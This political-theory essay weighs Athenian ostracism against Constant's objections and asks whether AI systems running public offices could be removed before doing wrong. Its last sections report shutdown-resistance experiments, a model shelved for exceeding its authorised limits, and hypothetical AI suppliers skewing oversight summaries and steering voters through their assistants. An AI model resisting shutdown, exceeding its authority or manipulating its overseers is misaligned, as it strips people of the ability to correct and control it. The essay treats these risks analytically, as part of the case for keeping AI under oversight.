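In *A Treatise on Government* (an old English title for the *Politics*), Aristotle starts from the premise that laws suit people who are roughly equal in birth and ability. If one man far surpasses everyone else, the others wrong him by treating him as an equal, and no law they make will fit him. Aristotle cites a fable in which the hares demanded equality and the lions asked where the hares' claws and teeth were. Democracies value equality above all, so they send such men away for a time.

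Aristotle compares ostracism with the advice that Periander, the tyrant of Corinth, gave to Thrasybulus, the tyrant of Miletus. Periander said nothing to the messenger but cut off the tallest ears of corn until the field was level. Thrasybulus understood that he should get rid of the leading men of his city. Aristotle thinks that oligarchies and democracies do much the same thing, and that the practice has some justification, just as a choirmaster will not let one man sing louder and better than the rest of the choir. He says that ostracism has "a kind of political justice" when the man's superiority is real, but that it is not absolutely just, and that a lawgiver would do better to design the constitution so that nobody needs it.

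The comparison with Periander shows that a tyrant could use this argument to justify removing anyone able to oppose him. Aristotle answers that good governments act for the common good and bad ones in their own interest. But he also complains that cities had used ostracism for factional ends, and nobody could check which purpose Athenian voters had in mind.

Aristotle also makes a large exception for a man who surpasses everyone in virtue. He says the best state should not expel such a man, and the citizens should willingly obey him as king. Few democrats would accept this. His argument for expulsion also applies only to men who stood far above their fellow citizens, and it is hard to believe that Damon, or even Aristides, did.

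### Constant's objection

The French liberal Benjamin Constant rejected ostracism in an 1819 lecture. He said the ancients understood liberty as a share in collective decisions, such as voting on laws and judging magistrates, and thought this compatible with the individual's complete subjection to the group. On that view, a city could expel anyone it liked. Constant thought modern people had rights that society had to respect. He had a recent case in mind. Some of his contemporaries had tried to introduce ostracism into France in 1802, as Salamanca explains.

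Constant said, "No-one has the right to exile a citizen unless he is legally convicted". He wanted a regular court to convict the man under a law that set exile as the penalty for his offence. He accepted that one man's influence could rival everyone else's in a small state, and that ostracism might seem useful there, but he denied that this danger gave society a right to exile anyone without such a conviction.

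An Athenian could reply that ostracism was legal, with a fixed procedure and a fixed term, but Constant also requires the law to name a forbidden act. People can then stay safe by not doing what the law forbids, whereas an Athenian could only try to avoid ostracism by being less prominent or making fewer enemies. The Athenians seem to have recognised that this was unusual, since their rules of 403 generally prohibited laws aimed at one person.

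Constant also claimed that whenever an assembly exiles someone for the public good, it harms that good, which consists in respect for law and legal forms. The argument is more convincing against a French assembly banishing people by special decree than against Athens, where ostracism was itself a legal form with strict limits.

### Was it a punishment at all?

Defenders of ostracism usually answer Constant by saying that it was not a punishment, so it did not require a conviction. Plutarch called it a humane way of satisfying resentment, which did no irreparable harm and only removed a man for ten years. The exile also kept his property and citizenship.

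Punishment usually combines a burden with an official judgement that the person deserves it. Ostracism involved no such judgement, and the Athenians trusted Xanthippus and Aristides with important commands soon after recalling them. Individual voters did sometimes assign blame, as when one wrote that Leagrus was a traitor.

Exile was still a burden, however lightly the city judged the man. Its effects, according to Constant, include taking a merchant from his trade, a husband from his wife and a father from his children. Keeping his land would have been some comfort to an Athenian exile, but he still had to spend ten years away.

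Modern states impose burdens on people who have done nothing wrong. They may quarantine a traveller with a dangerous disease, for example, and nobody thinks they must first convict him of a crime. But a doctor can test the traveller, who can dispute the result, and the quarantine ends when he is no longer infectious. An ostracised man had no hearing, and his exile lasted ten years unless the Assembly recalled him.

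An ostracised man was not accused of anything, which spared him disgrace but also left him no charge to disprove. The argument that ostracism was not a punishment therefore shows that it was milder than a conviction, but not that a city may expel an innocent man.

### Planning for the worst case

In *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens*, Lanni and Vermeule (2013) offer a justification for ostracism that does not depend on what the exile deserved. They use "precautionary constitutionalism" to mean designing institutions to prevent the worst political outcomes, even if this makes government work less well in ordinary times. They apply the idea to ostracism, the graphe paranomon, the lot, rotation in office and shared offices.

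Lanni and Vermeule quote Headlam's view that the Athenians chose officials by lot because it produced mediocre ones (extract in Equality by Lot, *Lanni and Vermeule*, 2012). A brilliant official might have done more for the city, but he might also have become too influential for the Assembly to control. Lanni and Vermeule present this as one of several reasons for using the lot.

Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* traces the same reasoning in later constitutional thought. The philosopher David Hume wrote that anyone designing a government should assume that every man in it is a knave. Even if some politicians are honest, it may be safest to plan for the bad ones if a bad ruler does more harm than a good one does good, or if nobody knows how many bad ones there are. Some opponents of the American constitution of 1787 went further and argued that the people should never grant a power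 that could be used to injure them, however unlikely such abuse was.

This gives the reason for acting early, which Aristotle's argument largely takes for granted. The Athenians did not need to prove that a man wanted to be tyrant if they might lose the democracy while waiting for proof.

### What the precaution could cost

Lanni and Vermeule conclude that selection by lot, rotation and shared offices lasted and worked, but that ostracism increased the risk of tyranny and domination. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule sorts objections to precautions in general into four kinds: they may fail to work, sacrifice other goods, increase the danger they are meant to prevent, or be unnecessary because a remedy is available afterwards. All four apply to ostracism to some extent.

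Ostracism failed when the men it threatened could control the vote. Kirshner regards the secret ballot, the minimum turnout and the requirement of two votes as safeguards against misuse. But they did not stop the deal against Hyperbolus, and the interval between the votes gave the rivals time to arrange it.

Most obviously, ostracism deprived Athens of able leaders. The Athenians needed Aristides and Xanthippus against Persia and were lucky to get them back in time. They also lost critics of the government. Kirshner argues that political opposition makes misrule riskier, because rivals have a reason to look for it and expose it. Pericles had no comparable critic once Thucydides son of Melesias was in exile. The historian Walker, quoted in Kagan's *The Origin and Purposes of Ostracism*, thought ostracism injured the state as much as it wronged the individual.

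The same case is the best evidence that ostracism could increase the danger of domination. If two powerful men keep each other in check, exiling one makes the other stronger. Pericles did not become a tyrant, but a more ambitious man in his position would have had fewer people to stop him. An exile might also join the city's enemies, as the Athenians feared Aristides would in 481. In theory, a powerful man who feared exile might even be tempted to seize the city before the vote.

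Ostracism does not seem to have made tyranny more likely overall. No ostracised Athenian is known to have returned to overthrow the democracy, and even Cimon left quietly. Both coups came after the last ostracism. The case of Pericles supports the weaker claim that ostracism could concentrate influence among those who remained.

Athenian courts could punish many abuses after the event, for example by fining a corrupt general or condemning a traitor. But a successful tyrant would have controlled the courts, so waiting until someone had seized power was a poor alternative to ostracism.

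### Expelling the wrong man or keeping him

Vermeule recommends weighing all the risks on both sides instead of trying to eliminate one of them. The voters at an ostracism could make two mistakes. They could expel a harmless leader or keep a dangerous one. Let *E* be the harm done by expelling a harmless man, *K* the harm prevented by expelling a dangerous one, and *q* the chance that the man is dangerous. Expelling him does more good than harm on average if

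*q* > *E* / (*E* + *K*)

Criminal courts treat wrongful conviction as the worse mistake. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer. If expelling a harmless citizen (*E*) is likewise ten times as bad as keeping a dangerous one (*K*), expulsion is justified only when the chance that he is dangerous is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A defender of ostracism would reverse the ratio, because a tyrant harms the whole city. If *K* is ten times *E*, a chance of about 9 per cent is enough.

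The same terms apply to the Athenian record. Of the ten men certainly ostracised, Hipparchus was a plausible threat and two others were possible ones. If all three were dangerous and the other seven were not, the exiles did more good than harm as long as *K* was more than 7/3 times *E*. If only Hipparchus was dangerous, *K* had to be more than nine times *E*. Preventing even one government as murderous as the Thirty would easily have outweighed nine mistaken exiles.

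This calculation strongly favours ostracism, but it assumes that the dangerous men would have become tyrants. If each man had only a 1 per cent chance of doing so, *K* would have to be 99 times *E*. Many people would still accept that for a sufficiently terrible tyranny, but they could accept much smaller chances too. If the feared disaster were bad enough, the same formula would justify exiling hundreds of people a year on slight suspicion. Athenian law prevented this by allowing only one exile a year. The formula has no such limit, which is a good reason to take Constant's objection seriously even if ostracism did more good than harm.

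The ten-year term reduces the harm of exiling a harmless man, but it may also reduce the protection gained by exiling a dangerous one. Some invented numbers show why both matter:

| Exile | Harm if he is harmless | Harm prevented if he is dangerous | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For life | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Ten years, and the danger passes | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Ten years, and the danger returns with him | 3 | 6 | 33% |

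A limited term makes exile easier to justify only if it reduces the harm of wrongly exiling someone by a larger proportion than it reduces the city's protection. This is likely when the danger depends on a particular war, a foreign patron or a new and fragile constitution. Hipparchus, for example, would have mattered less as a possible Persian governor once the elderly Hippias was dead. It is less likely when a man will still have his wealth and family connections when he returns. The Athenians apparently thought Megacles worth exiling again some fifteen years after the first time.

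Salamanca quotes Grote's view that the democracy outgrew ostracism, and that view fits the same reasoning. As the constitution became more secure, a dangerous man could do less harm by staying, so the case for expelling anyone weakened.

A limited exile also let the Assembly recall a man it had misjudged, whereas it could not vote out a tyrant once he was in power. This is a reason to prefer the precaution that voters can reverse, provided they are willing to admit they were wrong.

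### Limiting power instead of banning ideas

Political theorists have returned to ostracism because of a debate over how modern democracies should defend themselves. "Militant democracy" is the policy of restricting people or parties that would use democratic freedoms to destroy democracy. Germany, Israel, India and Turkey have all restricted or banned political organisations because of their aims.

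Kirshner doubts that a party's ideas are a good test of whether to exclude it. Politics deals with moral questions such as whether to go to war, so each side often thinks the other is pursuing something immoral. If that were enough to exclude a party, citizens could take part only in decisions about trivial matters. He also finds little firm evidence that religious parties, a common target of bans, are especially dangerous to democracy. His argument works well against bans on unpopular views, but less well against a ban on a party that openly promises to abolish elections, because that promise is evidence of what the party will do with power.

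On Kirshner's reading, a modern state that followed the Athenian example would be more concerned with a billionaire's political spending than with his opinions. Kirshner discusses American campaign finance law. Congress tried in 2002 to restrict spending by companies and unions, but the Supreme Court later struck down important parts of the law as violations of free speech. He warns against expecting much from any single reform. Rich donors who cannot give to a party may give to less accountable groups, and the Athenians had relied on new tribes and selection by lot as well as ostracism.

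Jan-Werner Müller at first classed ostracism as a way to remove a citizen's political rights, and considered it too blunt and permanent for modern use. Salamanca objects that ostracism was never permanent. Müller has since become more interested in what he calls individual militant democracy, in which the state might bar a person with a pattern of anti-democratic behaviour from running for office, or watch him more closely towards the end of his term. This partly answers Constant's objection, because a court could examine the pattern of behaviour and the politician could dispute it.

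Anthoula Malkopoulou prefers to leave the decision to ordinary citizens. She describes ostracism as a kind of negative election, in which people vote against someone instead of for him. This gives the exclusion democratic support that a court's order may lack, and a government cannot arrange it by appointing friendly judges. But a majority could also use such a vote to remove the only effective leader of an ethnic or religious minority, and unlike a court, it would not have to say what the leader did wrong.

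Salamanca thinks all these proposals focus too much on getting rid of people. She argues that modern exclusions will do little for democracy unless they also strengthen citizens' support for it, as she believes the Athenian vote did. Her warning is useful because a banned politician's followers remain and may become angrier.

### Recall, term limits and disqualification

Modern democracies have several ways to remove a politician or keep him out of office. They differ in whether anyone must first find him at fault:

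| Measure | Finding of fault needed? | Who decides? | What he loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostracism | No | Voters | Ten years' residence in the city |
| Recall election | Often not | Voters | His current office |
| Term limit | No | A general rule made in advance | The chance of another term |
| Disqualification | Usually yes | A court or legislature | The right to hold certain offices |

A recall election lets voters remove an official before his term ends. In 2003 Californians recalled Governor Gray Davis less than a year after re-electing him, and no court had to find that he had done anything wrong. In Britain, voters can petition to remove a member of parliament only after certain criminal convictions or a suspension from the House of Commons.

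Term limits apply to good and bad leaders alike. The Twenty-second Amendment to the American constitution prevents anyone from being elected president more than twice, however popular he is. Nobody has to judge his character, and his rivals cannot single him out. But term limits also remove some excellent leaders. Vermeule cites research that estimates a roughly one-in-eight chance that they make coups by rulers more likely, because a strong leader who cannot win another term has less reason to follow the rules.

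Disqualification normally depends on something the person has done. The US Senate, for example, can bar an official from future federal office after convicting him in an impeachment trial. Salamanca notes that Tom Ginsburg, Aziz Huq and David Landau mention ostracism as an early precedent in their proposal for disqualifying anti-democratic politicians, although it is a loose precedent because it required no charge.

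Democracies already accept recall and term limits, which can remove people from office even if they have done nothing wrong. This is easier to justify than ostracism because the public entrusts people with office but does not grant them the right to live at home with their families. Constant's objection has little force against a rule that returns a president to private life.

The Athenians had less reason to think that such a rule would be enough, because many of their leaders held no office, and a man who stayed in the city could go on speaking and organising. That is the best argument for exile over a milder measure. But it does not show that exile had to last ten years, and a ban on addressing the Assembly might have achieved much of the same effect while letting the man stay at home.

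## Could an AI-run office be removed before it has done wrong?

Constant objected to ostracism because it took an innocent man away from his home, his work and his family. The objection has much less force against switching off an AI system in a public office, since the system has no family. But the system may be harder to remove than an ostracised man was, because a government can run copies of one AI model in dozens of offices.

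An AI-run office is a public office in which an AI system makes the decisions, whoever holds the title. The nearest real case is Diella, the Albanian government's "virtual minister".

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's website for public services. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister who would fight corruption in how the state buys goods and services. Microsoft helped launch the project, according to the Associated Press' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025).

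The legal basis was two presidential decrees, which made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The decree of 12 September 2025 also appointed him prime minister, and the decree of 15 September appointed his cabinet. Because he held this responsibility, Rama gave the avatar his own speaking time when it addressed parliament, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

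Diella had a minister's title, but it is not clear that any power came with it. Rama said his government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (February 2026). Six months later the government had still not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders, as IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted. On this evidence Diella is not yet an AI-run office, but it is a useful case because Albanians have already had to argue about who is responsible for such a system and who can stop it.

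AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, answers directly to the prime minister, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. They accuse the two of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group, which they suspect of kidnapping a businessman to make him drop his appeals against the agency's tenders. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors have seized assets worth 40 million euros from five of the accused. None of them had been indicted by August 2026, and the suspect contracts did not include Diella's development.

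The case shows why a promise of impartial software was not enough to reassure people, although it does not show that anyone has tampered with Diella. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, told the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project that even an advanced system depends on the people who build it, supply its data and check its results. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power if the institutions using it lack integrity. Her party also asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud.

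### A tool, not a minister

Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without authority and had given the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor any law. The court dismissed their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

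Most of the reasons concerned what kind of case the deputies could bring. Radio Nacional (2026) explains that the disputed provisions addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as general legislation. The complaint about the president's powers might have belonged in a dispute between institutions, but the deputies had not identified any power of their own that he had infringed. The Athenians also distinguished between general rules and decisions about particular matters, but they had a type of prosecution for each.

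The court also held that Diella had never become a member of the cabinet. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), an Albanian account of the judgment, the court described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the constitutional rules on who may hold office, and on which posts one person may not hold together, therefore do not apply to it. Similarly, Athenian speakers escaped the audit because they had influence but no office.

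The judges filled this gap by holding the human official responsible. They said that using AI cannot create or transfer a public power, so the official given the power by law must answer for whatever he does through the system. They also said that government use of AI needs a clear legal basis, human oversight and protection against bias, and that it must be possible to suspend a system if someone may be manipulating or compromising its data.

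That last condition would allow a removal before any harm had happened, but on the ground of a particular risk to the data, not the amount of power the system has. Radio Nacional's account of the principle also doesn't specify who would order the suspension or how much evidence they would need.

The ruling left open whether Diella's appointment was constitutional. The Bosnian broadcaster ATV stressed that the court had found only that it could not review the appointment on the grounds the deputies raised. One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped once it found that the provisions were not general rules. He worried that discussing claims nobody had made might prevent other people from bringing them later. Diella's appointment and operation remain in force, according to TV Klan (2026).

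Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the merits, because a minister must be a natural person who takes political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, and so was more than a matter of image.

The dissenters' rule would be easier to enforce, since anyone can see whether a minister is human. But it would not prevent an AI-run office, because a human minister could hold the title and sign whatever the system recommended. He would satisfy both the majority and the dissenters. To find out who made the decisions, somebody would have to check how often he rejected a recommendation and whether he had the time and information to do so.

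### Who can withdraw an AI system today?

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to ask a company that provides general-purpose AI models to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

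The Act requires "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before the Commission can make the second kind of request, but it does not repeat this condition for a withdrawal. Read literally, Article 93 might therefore allow the Commission to request the withdrawal of a model whose provider had broken no rule. The Commission would still have to explain why withdrawal was necessary, and the provider could challenge it in court, whereas an ostracised Athenian was given no reasons and could not appeal. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

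The American government gave less explanation in June 2026 when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known software weaknesses that other public models could also find. This account comes from a company with a product to defend, but nobody disputes that the models went offline.

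The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Like ostracism, the Anthropic order temporarily removed something powerful without a published charge. But officials, not voters, made the decision, and they had a specific security worry. The commitments also gave Anthropic a way to get the models back, whereas an Athenian exile could not shorten his ten years by promising to behave better.

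A developer can also withdraw its own model. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In the company's tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI acted before the public could use the model, but it did so because it had found a defect, and nobody outside the company voted on the decision.

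None of these is removal without fault by a public vote. A state that wanted one would have to create it.

### Whose name goes on the ballot?

The Albanian judges, politicians and experts argued about responsibility and data, not ostracism. We can only infer from the Athenian record whether ostracism could work on an AI model, and the examples below use invented numbers.

Athenian voters had to name a single person, but an AI model comes in versions, and a company may sell several at once. The American order named two models, and Anthropic kept all its others running.

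If voters could name any version of a model, they might split their votes. Suppose 3,000 people want to remove a company's model but divide equally between three versions of it, while 1,400 people name a rival. The rival is removed, even though fewer than half as many people voted against it. If a company renames its model after losing a vote, the removal may have no effect.

Voting on suppliers instead of models would solve both problems, but it would remove a company's harmless products along with the one people feared. It might also miss some copies, because a second company may have built its own product on the first company's model and sold it to the government under another name. Officials would need a reliable register of which model each product uses.

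### One office out of seventy

Exile worked because much of a leader's influence depended on his being in the city. An exiled leader could write to his friends, but he could no longer speak in the Assembly. After his exile, Thucydides son of Melesias apparently never led an effective opposition again.

Suppose a government has 100 offices and one model makes the decisions in 70 of them. Removing it from the office where it has caused the most alarm leaves it in 69. At the Athenian limit of one removal a year, it would take 21 years to bring the model below half of the offices, and longer if it gained new ones.

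| Measure | Offices the model keeps | Offices that must change at once |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from one office | 69 | 1 |
| A limit of 25 offices for any model | 25 | 45 |
| Removal of the model everywhere | 0 | 70 |

The vote therefore has to remove the model from government entirely, not just from one office. This makes it far more disruptive than an ostracism. When the Athenians exiled Cimon, they lost one of ten generals, and the other nine could carry on.

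Even complete removal might leave some of the model's influence in place. Officials could still be following rules it drafted or using its old risk scores to choose contractors. Staff in the other 30 offices might consult it privately, much as Pericles consulted Damon. A company might also have trained the replacement on the old model's answers, so that some of the same habits returned. An exile's ideas could also outlast his departure, but he did not usually leave a successor trained to answer as he would.

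### Information for the voters

Athenian politicians organised against their rivals, so voters did not judge in complete isolation. But no politician could talk privately with thousands of voters at once, or write most of the reports they used to judge him.

An AI supplier might be able to do both. Its model could run the offices, summarise their performance for parliament, and answer a citizen who asked at home whether the model should stay. If the summaries left out failures, the overseers would have trouble noticing. This could happen without any plan by the model or its owner, since a system that misjudges bids because it misreads a certain kind of document may make the same mistake when it checks its own work.

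Recent experiments suggest that AI persuasion is strong enough to matter. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Some training methods and instructions made the models much more persuasive, but also tended to make them less accurate. In a 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

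Both studies tested persuasion on other topics, among people who had agreed to take part. Voters deciding whether to remove an AI system would also hear from its critics, and many would distrust what it told them about itself. The persuasive effect could easily be smaller than in the experiments.

In a close vote, however, a small effect would be enough to change the result. Suppose 7,500 people vote, of whom 3,200 intend to name supplier A, 2,900 supplier B, and 1,400 others. If A's assistant persuades one in twenty of the people who intended to name A to name B instead, 160 votes move, and B is removed with 3,060 votes against it to A's 3,040.

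Individual voters' ordinary mistakes would partly cancel out, because some would favour A and others B. A shared source of advice pushes many people in the same direction, and a larger turnout does not correct for that. The best remedy would probably be for people outside the supplier's control to collect the evidence before the vote, for example by checking a random sample of decisions by hand. A second AI system could help them, but only if it did not share the first one's faults.

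### Is there a replacement?

The Athenians could usually replace an exile because they had other speakers. The exile had ten days to settle his affairs before he left.

Anthropic had much less time. It received the American order at 5.21 pm and announced the same day that it had to disable both models. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company said it had to disable the models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Customers could still use its other models, and Fable 5 returned after nineteen days.

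A public office might not cope so well without its AI system. Its staff may have forgotten how to do the work themselves, or most of them may have left. Another supplier's model would need access to the records and some testing before anyone could rely on it. If all the serious rivals depended on the same data centres, changing supplier might not provide much independence.

The condition for expelling a man who may be dangerous, *q* > *E*/(*E* + *K*), shows how much a ready replacement would matter. Suppose that moving one office to another system does 1 unit of harm, and that leaving a dangerous model in all 70 offices would do 1,000 (*K*). Removing the model everywhere does 70 units of harm (*E*), so it is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 70/1,070, or about 6.5 per cent. If the government has tested replacements that cut the harm of each move to a tenth, the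 threshold falls to 7/1,007, or about 0.7 per cent.

Removing the model from one office means a loss of only 1 unit. But if the model is dangerous because it controls most of the government, it is nearly as dangerous with 69 offices as with 70. Removing it from one office would then prevent almost no harm, so even strong suspicion would not justify the removal.

A government that wants to be able to remove a model that has done nothing wrong therefore has to prepare long before the vote. It might keep some human staff in every office, or regularly run a few offices on a different system. This would cost money every year, even when nobody wanted to remove the model. But without it the vote would be an empty threat, because citizens would know that removing the model would close most of their public services.

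### Would the target leave?

Ostracism also depended on the exile's obedience, which was easier to get because he kept his property and could expect to return.

Removing an AI model from an office means having people switch it off, so a government needs the cooperation of whoever runs it, which may be the owner, a cloud company, or the government's own staff. Anthropic obeyed the American order within hours even though it thought the concern was minor. A company with dozens of government contracts would have more to lose and might go to court before complying.

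There is also some evidence that models can interfere with their own shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple tasks and warned them that they might be shut down before finishing. Some models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed to allow it. The setting was artificial, and the result does not show that a model in a real office would resist or that its operators would fail to stop it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra are relevant here even if they did not involve shutdown, because a government would be unwise to rely on the obedience of a model that does not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

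It could instead make sure that the people with the power to cut off the model's access could do so without the model's help. They should also practise doing it. Copies outside the government's control are a harder problem. If a developer has published a model so that anyone can run it, no vote can recall every copy, though the state can still refuse to use the model.

Voting out an AI system would not remove its owner's influence. Rama said of Diella, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father", according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). He was half joking, but the decrees do put him in charge of the system. If Albanians voted Diella out, Rama would still be prime minister, so the vote would not help if the worry was about the person behind the system.

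### Two suppliers against a third

Hyperbolus went into exile because two stronger men combined their followers against him. Large AI suppliers could try the same thing.

Suppose supplier A runs 45 of the 100 offices, B runs 40 and C runs 15. Of 100,000 voters, 36,000 intend to name A for removal, 34,000 B, 5,000 C and the rest others. A and B then have their assistants advise everyone to name C. If 30 per cent of the people who would have named A or B follow the advice, C has 26,000 votes against it, A has 25,200 and B has 23,800. C is removed, and if A and B divide its offices, they run all 100.

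The suppliers could trust each other more easily than Nicias and Alcibiades could. Because the ballot was secret, neither man could check whether the other's followers had kept the bargain, but A could ask B's assistant whom to vote against. But journalists could ask it too, and the companies would risk prosecution for colluding against a competitor. They might prefer to pay for an ordinary advertising campaign against C, which would be harder to prohibit.

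The law could protect C from this by letting voters name only suppliers with more than, say, 25 offices. But once a state has decided how many offices are too many, it hardly needs the vote. It could apply the limit to every supplier automatically, as a term limit applies to every president, without anyone having to organise against a supplier. A vote would still be useful if power depended on something other than the number of offices, such as one model's control over the police or the public accounts.

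### Suspending what an AI system has drafted

The graphe paranomon may be easier to adapt, because it dealt with one measure at a time. A state could apply two of its rules to measures drafted by an AI system. A challenged measure would be suspended until trial, and a named person would answer for proposing it.

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the Albanian government used for its virtual minister, Diella, sued in early 2026 and asked the court to suspend Diella until it gave a final ruling. She said she had agreed to appear as a digital assistant, not as a minister. The government called the lawsuit meaningless. Her case concerns her image, not Diella's powers, and she needs a judge to order the suspension, whereas an Athenian prosecutor could suspend a proposal simply by swearing an oath.

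An automatic suspension would be a strong protection against an AI-drafted measure that officials had not understood, because it would delay the measure until somebody explained it in public. It would also be easy to abuse, as Diondas's long delay of Demosthenes' crown suggests. One person using AI to write complaints could challenge thousands of measures in a day. A modern version would need a short deadline for the hearing, a penalty like Athens's for hopeless challenges, and exceptions for urgent matters such as hospital supplies.

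The number of decisions causes a further difficulty. A procurement system that made 1,000 decisions a day would take a month to match the 30,000 decrees that Hansen estimates for the Assembly between 403 and 322. An official who had to approve all 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. His name would be on every decision, but he would not have had time to consider them properly.

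It would make more sense to name an official as the mover of the rules the system uses to decide, such as how it scores a bid. He could study those rules properly and defend them in court. A challenge to a rule would suspend it, along with any decisions made under it that had not yet taken effect. People who thought the system had misapplied a sound rule would still need an ordinary appeal.

The Albanian court's insistence that a human official remains responsible supports the same conclusion. But Athenian politicians sometimes paid another man to propose their decrees, and a minister could similarly have a junior employee approve the rules. The named official should therefore have the authority to change the system or turn it off.

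The minister who puts his name on an AI-drafted measure must also be someone the courts can try. In the month that Bisha's lawsuit became public, Albanians were arguing about their deputy prime minister, whom an anti-corruption court had suspended before trial over alleged misconduct in public tenders. The Constitutional Court left the suspension in force without ruling on whether it was lawful. Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) reported that prosecutors had asked parliament to lift her immunity, but the ruling majority had put off the question for more than six weeks. Apollodorus had no such protection when a court punished him for his decree on the war fund. If a minister's allies can keep him out of court, putting his name on a measure will do little to make him careful.
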